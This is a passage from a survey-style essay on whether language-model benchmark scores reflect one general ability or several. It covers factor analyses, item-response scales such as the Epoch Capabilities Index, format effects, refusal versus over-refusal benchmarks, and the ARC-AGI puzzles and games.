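Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, ran one of the first such analyses, on 29 language models and 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors explained the scores best. They named these factors comprehension, reasoning, and language modeling (predicting the next words of a text). The factors overlapped considerably, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modeling. The three labels are tentative because the three-factor model fitted the data worse than psychologists normally accept, which Burnell and colleagues expected with so few language models.

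Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analyzed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and 88 from the GLUE leaderboard. He reported that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. In a follow-up, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) removed redundant entries from 3,862 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, leaving 591. These models' scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73.

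Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to divide into human-like abilities, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory that Freiesleben recommends as a starting point. They couldn't get a model of that kind to fit. The model that did fit had a general factor that affected every test and accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

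"Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models" calls the general factor in language models' test scores "artificial general ability". The paper's subtitle raises the question of whether this factor indicates general intelligence or achievement. A student can do well in every subject because they learn quickly or because they have had years of lessons in all of them. Either would produce positive correlations between scores in different subjects, so the correlations between models' test scores can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

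### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and both research groups found that their main factor was related to size. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The factor may therefore be just an indirect measure of size.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of language and logic puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two tasks that involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. The lowest was 0.11, between a task about sports and a puzzle about who is lying.

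Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted the score on each task from a model's size, and correlated the parts of the scores that size did not predict. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and the correlations between a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% of the total variance to 49%.

Size explains some of the correlation between tasks, but most of it remains after accounting for size. The curves suggest the same thing. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. If the tasks had only size in common, no pair should correlate at much more than 0.52, and the average pair should be well below that.

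In the same thesis, Kearns also fitted an ordinary five-factor model, in which the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance (the variance that all the factors explain together). Kearns suspected that this factor was a proxy for size and built another model that allowed for size explicitly. In that model, the largest factor accounted for only 41%. But the new model also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way scores level off near 0% and 100%. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the largest factor again accounted for 41%, so the rescaling explains most of the drop.

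It is also unclear how much of the effect of model size we should remove. If larger models reason better because they are larger, removing the effect of size also removes some of the reasoning ability that the tests are supposed to measure. The shoe-size example is different because the size of a child's feet doesn't affect how well they read.

### A test on recent models

Companies seldom publish the size of their best models anymore, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates instead. Zhu took scores from the July 6, 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, whose operator runs every model with the same harness. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning or effort setting. Zhu kept 421 that had enough scores, and 96 of these had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

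Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid or practical work. One was GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and the others tested work in a computer terminal, banking procedures, and software tool use. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure something that academic tests don't.

The twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average, as in the worked example above, and the first eigenvalue was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total variance. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 threshold that parallel analysis set from random data of the same size, so Zhu kept one factor. Kaiser's rule and the scree plot also supported keeping one.

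Zhu had written down four hypotheses in advance, one of them in two parts:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| The dominant factor tracks release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance, and more than for any other factor | 50.5%, the highest of the three | Yes |
| Adjusting for date makes it less dominant | Its share falls by at least 15 points | Fell by 14.9 points | No |
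| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor remains after adjusting for date | Only one factor remained | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Clear overall gain, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Clear gain overall and on three of the four | Yes, with linear methods |

One factor clearly dominates, but its exact share of the common variance depends on the method. A factor's share is always 100% if it is the only factor, so Zhu had to extract three factors to calculate the 74.5%, even though every rule for choosing the number of factors supported only one. The share rose to 90.2% when Zhu used one row per underlying model, and to 94.5% when Zhu used ranks instead of scores.

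The result in the third row could easily have gone the other way. To adjust for date, Zhu estimated how each benchmark's scores rose over time, subtracted the trend, and repeated the factor analysis on what remained. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point threshold. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall or with one twice as large as the threshold. The original plan used one row of data per model, which would have given a fall of 24.1 points and a pass. The threshold also came from a misreading of Kearns's 72% and 41%, as Zhu acknowledges. Zhu kept the threshold and reported the failure, but we can conclude little from it.

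The economic benchmarks' failure to form their own factor is more informative. In the three-factor version, which Zhu treats as exploratory, all four loaded on the same factor, at between 0.50 and 1.01. But a benchmark of hard terminal tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, loaded on that factor at 0.82, and a test of broad knowledge loaded at 0.69. So even if the factor is real, "economic" may be the wrong name for it.

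To test the last hypothesis, which concerns prediction, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, testing the predictions on models not used to fit them. The simplest useful predictor, a model's average score on the other benchmarks, explained 77% of the variance. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81% and reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The first factor alone explained only 11%, so a plain average summarized a model's overall level much better than the supposedly dominant factor.

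Those results came from ridge regression, a linear method that limits how much weight each predictor can have. Elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same gain. But with two methods based on decision trees, the three factors did worse than the average on all four economic benchmarks, by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu prefers the linear result because the tree methods made larger errors throughout and probably had too few models to learn from. That preference is reasonable, but the plan didn't specify which method's result to use, and the gain is small. The result is moderate evidence that a single number leaves out some useful information.

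The structural test showed no separate economic factor, yet in the predictive test several factors predicted economic scores better than one index did. Zhu explains that these results are compatible because a second factor has to be fairly large to survive parallel analysis with 96 models, whereas even a small improvement in prediction can be statistically clear. Zhu's second eigenvalue was 0.91, and the one in the invented example of math and coding benchmarks was 0.87 even though the division between math and coding was real.

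The predictive gain doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special, either. The three factors also predicted seven of the eight other benchmarks better than the average did. When Zhu held out one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Holding out all four at once would be a stricter test, but Zhu didn't run it.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every benchmark. This is rare, because old models have no scores on new benchmarks and developers don't run new models on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) handles the missing scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

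They assume that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model *m*, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. The expected score approaches 100% as capability rises above the difficulty and 0% as it falls below. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes with capability.

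Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the first, which puts its capability 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the second, which puts its capability 10 points below. The second benchmark must therefore be 20 points harder. Model B has taken only the second and scores 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 10 points more capable than A, and we can predict that it would score about 88% on the first benchmark.

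With real data, the comparisons don't agree this neatly, so Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fitted all the scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does stretching the scale while flattening the slopes to match. So they had to fix the zero and the unit arbitrarily, using WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark.

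The single scale worked fairly well, explaining 81% of the variance on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

Ho and colleagues assumed that one number was enough to describe a model's ability, and they acknowledge that this isn't literally true. A good fit shows that the assumption is a useful approximation for the benchmarks they used. They also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the results, and that their collection probably has too much math and reasoning in it. If most of the benchmarks tested coding, the scale would mostly reflect coding ability.

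Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. According to its *Methodology*, the index now uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range with a 90% interval. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable a model is. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

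The same increase in score can represent different gains in overall capability, even on two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale. WeirdML's slope is 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more capability points to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points.

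The order of models on the index is more trustworthy than the distances between them. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modeling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection seems right, because a curve other than the logistic could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. It would usually still rank a clearly stronger model above a clearly weaker one.

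Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low value despite being excellent in its own field, and that some developers optimize their models for popular benchmarks. It now publishes separate indexes for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a value of 160 for math and 155 overall does as well on math benchmarks as a typical model with an overall value of 160.

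### Why scores rise together

Benchmark scores could rise together whether or not models have one general ability. Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers work to meet that demand.

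Benchmark scores look much the same whether they reflect one general ability or separate skills that developers improve at the same time. Suppose the twelve benchmarks in the earlier example, which correlate at 0.79, measure twelve unrelated skills. Developers work on all twelve every year, so a model's release date accounts for 79% of the variance in each score, and the remaining variance is unrelated across benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks would still correlate at 0.79 and the first eigenvalue would still be 9.69, but the "general factor" would reflect only release date.

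Progress has been fast enough for this to be a serious concern. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. By the formula above, a 14-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to 75% on WeirdML and from 50% to 95% on ARC-AGI. Almost any two tests will rank two models in the same order if one model is several years newer. Epoch AI makes this point about its own correlations, some of which cover models released between 2019 and 2025.

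In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, and one factor still dominated after adjusting for date. But this remaining pattern can also arise without a single general ability. Among models released in the same month, those from richer companies may be better at everything because their developers could afford more training data of every kind. Similarly, expensive cars tend to be faster, quieter and better at braking than cheap ones because the manufacturer spent more on each of these qualities, not because one part is responsible for all three.

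Burnham finds some evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. The first component of Epoch AI's data explained about half of the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and math from models with the opposite profile. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced math as a side effect. Burnham considers this weak evidence and gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialized training data, which they might not need if improvements in one skill carried over freely to others. The spending isn't decisive evidence either, because the specialized training may itself improve other skills.

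There is also evidence that a general ability underlies scores on different benchmarks. Early large language models learned mainly by predicting ordinary text from the web, yet they overtook specialized systems on many language tasks without being trained for each one. That would be hard to explain if every skill needed separate work. Probably some training helps with many tasks and some with only a few, and the balance may have changed as developers began to train models on more specialized problems.

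The choice of benchmarks also affects the answer. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its single factor partly as a sign of a fault in current testing, because the factor suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreement over the number of factors partly to the fact that researchers don't yet have a broad enough set of tests for AI. Raji and colleagues' objection applies here too, because factor analysis can show that the benchmarks in a set have a lot in common, but not whether the result holds for abilities they don't test.

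More correlations between benchmark scores won't settle whether the scores reflect one general ability, but experiments could. A developer could train copies of one model on a single skill, such as chess or contract law, and measure whether unrelated skills improve. They should improve if the scores reflect one general ability, but not if the scores correlate for other reasons. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data and checking whether the results follow the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

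Until someone does this on a large scale, a high general score is a good reason to expect above-average results on another benchmark of a familiar kind, whether or not the scores reflect one general ability. It is a much weaker reason to expect success at a task that developers have never tested or trained for.

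## Whether benchmarks with different labels measure different abilities

Developers usually publish a model's scores under headings such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. If two of these headings cover the same ability, high scores under both partly repeat one result, so they are weaker evidence of breadth than high scores for two different abilities.

Two tests can agree because they measure the same ability or because they use the same format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A researcher measures several traits by several methods each, then puts all the correlations in one table. Here is an invented example with two traits and two methods:

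| | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.70 | | |
| Knowledge, written answers | 0.55 | 0.35 | |
| Reasoning, written answers | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Tests of the same trait by different methods correlate at 0.55 and 0.50, which is evidence of convergent validity. Tests that share neither trait nor method correlate at only 0.35 and 0.30, so the traits seem to be at least partly distinct. But the highest correlations, 0.70 and 0.65, are between tests of different traits by the same method. A model that is good at ruling out wrong options would do well on both multiple-choice tests, whatever they were about. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the correlations between tests of the same trait by different methods to be higher than those between tests of different traits by the same method. With three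 or more traits, they wanted the correlations among traits to follow the same pattern under every method.

Psychological tests often failed as measures of the traits they were named for. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of pupils' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of pupils' honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of a different trait. Three parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, and most of their correlations with parts of a mental alertness test were higher.

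### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. The models ranged from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. Few benchmarks come in several formats, so the researchers couldn't fill in a complete matrix. Instead, they gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label and tested whether benchmarks with the same label ranked models more similarly than those with different labels.

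To choose the labels, they took short phrases from the paper that introduced each benchmark. They used the categories of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, where these existed, and otherwise grouped similar phrases themselves. This gave four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels. Some labels are very broad. "Reasoning", for example, includes grade-school math, law school admission puzzles, and filling in missing database entries.

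They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one. On the other four, the ranking of three models differed from HELM's, and scores seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". Of the 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong.

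Among the remaining capability benchmarks, excluding summarization, pairs with the same label had almost exactly the same average rank correlation as pairs with different labels. We therefore can't predict which other benchmarks a test will correlate with from the fact that it is called a reasoning test.

Desai and colleagues also compared individual answers. They took two benchmarks at a time, hid a fifth of the answers, and predicted them with a simple version of the logistic model from the previous section. They did this once with a single ability for each AI model across both benchmarks, and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much this probability rose with two abilities instead of one.

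| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two over-refusal tests | 0.010 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, the second row should show a clearly larger gain than the first and third. It doesn't, and Desai and colleagues conclude that the tests do not measure distinguishable concepts. However, the gain from assuming separate abilities was slightly larger for two reasoning tests than for a reasoning test and a knowledge test. The lack of a clear distinction may therefore arise because "reasoning" covers an assortment of tasks, rather than because reasoning and knowledge are the same ability.

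The prompts may have contributed too. For example, the prompts for the law school puzzles told models to reply with only a letter, so most models could not write out their reasoning. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) cites an earlier finding that writing out reasoning does not help on MMLU but helps a lot on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning and knowledge tests might separate better if models could reason at length.

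Other labels do distinguish benchmarks somewhat. Epoch AI found correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them for benchmarks grouped as math, coding, reasoning and other. Perhaps labels that name a kind of work are more informative than labels that name a mental ability.

### The effect of scoring format

Desai and colleagues found strong signs of what Campbell and Fiske called method variance. Some bias benchmarks score gender and race separately. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark agreed far better than gender scores from different benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores should have agreed better.

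They then pooled all the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and tried to predict how strongly each pair would correlate from whether the two shared a format and whether they shared a concept. The formats were multiple choice, free text that must match a key, and free text that a language model judges. Sharing a format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they only distinguished judged benchmarks from all the others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058, which is no evidence that sharing a concept matters.

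The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine of the ten refusal benchmarks use a judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. Being scored by a judge therefore almost always coincides with testing refusal, and the regression can hardly separate the two. The most useful case is the tenth refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice part of SG-Bench. It grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks and correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests, which suggests that format matters, but it is only one benchmark. The three-way comparison is better because the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple choice and free text.

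Asking the same questions in two formats is a more direct test, and the results so far are mixed. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in multiple-choice and free-response versions. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, a model passed one version and failed the other, and neither format was consistently easier. Six of the 16 came from one case about the spine, which all seven models passed as free response but only one passed as multiple choice. Some verdicts might also have changed if the models had answered the same version twice.

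*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the answer format often reversed the ranking of three small models. But in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered 150 news questions in two answer formats, and their ranking was the same in both. Format may matter less when a question has one short factual answer than when it calls for judgment. A ranking that holds in two formats is better evidence of an ability than one from a single format.

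### Labels that mislead, and one pair that separates

In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

BBQ was the only bias benchmark that developers reported when they released GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). An improvement in this score could therefore come from better reasoning, with no change in the model's attitudes. However, the bias benchmarks often hardly correlate with each other, so even a weak correlation with reasoning could exceed BBQ's correlation with them. BBQ might still be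 a sound test of one kind of bias that the others miss.

Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful. With both scored so that higher is better, scores on the two kinds of benchmark had an average correlation of −0.42. Treating them as measures of separate abilities helped far more than it did for any other pair of labels.

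The single-ability model's poor predictions don't show that the two tests are independent. The model can't represent scores that move in opposite directions, so it would also predict badly if a high score on one test and a low score on the other reflected the same trait. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 with complete scores. Two refusal benchmarks correlated at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with an over-refusal benchmark. All three belonged to one factor, which the researchers called refusal strictness.

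A refusal score can't replace an over-refusal score, even if both mostly reflect how strict the model is. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the refusal test and fail the over-refusal test. Because being stricter raises a model's result on one test and lowers it on the other, a model that does well on both must be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What five high scores add up to

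Suppose a developer reports high scores on five tests with different names. To estimate how much separate information such a set carries, Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use a measure called effective dimensionality. With the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ from the previous section, it is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If five rescaled scores all correlate with each other at $r$, this becomes

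$$D = \frac{5}{1 + 4r^2}.$$

The effective number of independent dimensions is 5 for five unrelated tests and 1 for five tests that rank models identically. If each pair of tests correlates at 0.68, the median Epoch AI found for benchmarks in different categories, the number is only 1.75. Sha and Zhao found a similar value, 1.7, for the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Two of those scores, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96.

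The five high scores are still direct evidence that the model can do those five sets of tasks. They are weaker evidence that it can do a sixth, because the first high score would already lead us to expect the other four to be fairly high.

Even so, we shouldn't keep only two of the tests, because effective dimensionality gives little weight to small differences that can matter to a user. The model with the highest average on the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 441st out of 4,576 on the leaderboard's math benchmark. Effective dimensionality also depends on which models are in the sample. In one selection of 188 models, scores on that math benchmark and on MuSR, a reasoning test, correlated at −0.64, but across all 4,576 models the correlation was about 0.50.

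The number of labels is a poor guide to a benchmark's breadth. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects but an effective dimensionality of 1.1 across them. BigCodeBench has one label, practical coding, but Sha and Zhao found eight or nine dimensions in it beyond what chance would produce. A developer who wants to show breadth should look for tests that correlate weakly with the ones the model has already passed. A test with random scores would also meet that condition, so the new test should correlate with another test of the same ability, preferably in a different format.

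### Distinct abilities that rise together

A correlation between benchmark scores doesn't prove that the benchmarks measure the same ability. Scores would also rise together if developers improved separate abilities at the same time, a possibility that Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, calls "contingent". Campbell and Fiske's method for checking whether tests measure different traits needs test-takers who are strong in one trait and weak in another, and developers have little reason to build such models.

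Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately on models released before October 2024 and on later ones. The benchmarks did not separate by capability label in either group. This makes it less likely that the result comes only from comparing old models with new ones, but each group still covers more than a year of releases and a wide range of model sizes.

They also acknowledge that they did not adjust for the general factor, which could hide real differences. Suppose a general factor accounts for all of the 0.68 correlation between categories in Epoch AI's figures. It then explains 68% of the variance in each score and leaves 32%. Tests in the same category share another 11%, so after removing the general factor they would correlate at 0.11/0.32, or about 0.34, while tests in different categories would not correlate at all. The categories would then look clearly distinct. The same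 adjustment might not separate "reasoning" from "knowledge", because Desai and colleagues did not find higher correlations within each label than between the two.

Two abilities can be distinct even when they are very highly correlated. Paquin and Jain analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models to MMLU and estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and math subjects and ability in the others. A statistical model with two abilities still predicted hidden answers better than one with a single ability. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because someone who picked the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the top 50 for science and math.

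*AI Cartography* removes the general factor from benchmark scores and examines what affects the remaining variation. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions, this variation was weakly related to a model's size and strongly related to how its developers had tuned it. Some kinds of tuning were associated with better instruction-following but worse results on MuSR. That is hard to explain if the tests measure only one ability, although the remaining variation includes the effects of each benchmark's format as well as any special skill.

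The findings of Desai and colleagues have other limits. They used only single-turn tasks that software could score, nearly all in English, so their results may not apply to agents that work for hours with tools. Many of the benchmarks' makers also described what they were measuring vaguely, so weak agreement between two tests may only mean that their makers had different things in mind. This is especially likely for safety, where the right behavior can depend on the user and the setting.

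Whether reasoning and knowledge are one ability or two that rise together may not matter much for comparing existing models. It matters more when a developer trains a model differently. If the abilities are separate, a model trained heavily on logic but not on facts could get an excellent reasoning score and know very little, and evaluators could not predict that gap from past correlations.

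## Abstract reasoning puzzles: the ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles and games that a model should never have seen, so they directly test whether strong models can handle something new. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a system can acquire it from built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of practice.

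### Intelligence as efficient learning

To judge how well people learn, we need to know what they knew at the start and how much they practiced. Suppose that two students pass the same Finnish exam, one after three months of study and the other after three years. If the first student grew up speaking Estonian, a closely related language, the shorter study time doesn't show that this student is the better learner.

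Chollet reasons in the same way about machines. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. If we leave out the weights he attaches to different tasks, his formula is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

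The numerator is larger the more a task differs from anything the system has encountered. A Go program that needs millions of practice games could beat every human player and still have a low value for the whole fraction.

Nobody can fill in this formula for a language model, because nobody knows exactly what a model has learned from its training data. Chollet avoided this problem by choosing tasks that nobody has practiced and that require only knowledge nearly everyone has. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this shared knowledge as knowing that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things move as if they had goals. The foundation, usually called ARC Prize, is a nonprofit that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started in 2024 to run the tests.

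Here is an invented puzzle in the style of the first version. The test-taker sees three pairs of colored grids and has to work out how to turn the left grid of each pair into the right one.

- In the first pair, the left grid has a large hollow blue square and a small blue L. On the right, the inside of the square is yellow.
- In the second, there is a small hollow rectangle and a large blue C. Only the inside of the rectangle turns yellow.
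- In the third, an irregular closed loop turns yellow inside, and a solid blue square stays as it was.

After the first pair, the rule could be to fill the largest shape, fill squares, or fill any closed shape. The second pair rules out the first two options, and the third pair rules out filling only rectangles. The test grid contains two closed loops and a square outline with one cell missing. The right answer fills both loops and leaves the broken square unfilled, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A person sees the grids as pictures, but a language model normally gets each one as rows of digits, with a different digit for each color.

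### How models caught up on the grid puzzles

People found the first version, ARC-AGI-1, easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98%, and that an average puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. Machines did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although language models had improved greatly at other tasks over that period.

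OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% in December 2024. With 172 times as much computing power, it reached 87.5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were not public.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules are more complicated and several may apply in sequence. More than 400 people took part in the calibration. Each puzzle was solved by at least two people, and puzzles took about 300 seconds on average. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, where programs must run without internet access. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles.

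ARC Prize suspects that some of this progress came from practice. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, very little in the real test would be new to the model. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while reasoning about an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the color code. The model had clearly seen ARC material before, which is unsurprising because the practice puzzles are public. The example doesn't show how much this familiarity raised the score.

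Very narrow systems can also get moderate scores. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest. ARC Prize lists Beam 1.0, a far more versatile language model from the company Reflection, at 23.5%, though the two models may not have been tested on the same puzzles. A score from a system built for these puzzles is therefore much weaker evidence of general ability than the same score from a general-purpose model.

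### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, then presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for a model contains an instruction to win the game, but no explanation of what winning involves or what any key does.

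In an invented example, the arrow keys move a white block, and a striped tile turns the block red. The level ends when a red block enters a red outline. A player has to discover the controls, notice what the tile does, guess that the outline is the target, and plan a route. The next level adds a second tile that reverses the controls.

The designers banned letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They rejected levels that random play would beat more than once in 10,000 tries, though the first level of a game could be easier. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

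The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Thinking is free, and so is any other step that doesn't change the game. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 1.15. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so the game's score is

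$$E = \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + 3S_3 + 4S_4 + 5S_5}{15}.$$

Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 1)/15, or about 47%. A cap also keeps great efficiency on early levels from making up for levels the model failed to finish.

A low score can mean that a model completed few games, or that it completed many but took far more actions than humans do. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level of every game just before that limit would score only 4%, the same as a model that completed 4% of the games perfectly and none of the others.

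### How well people do

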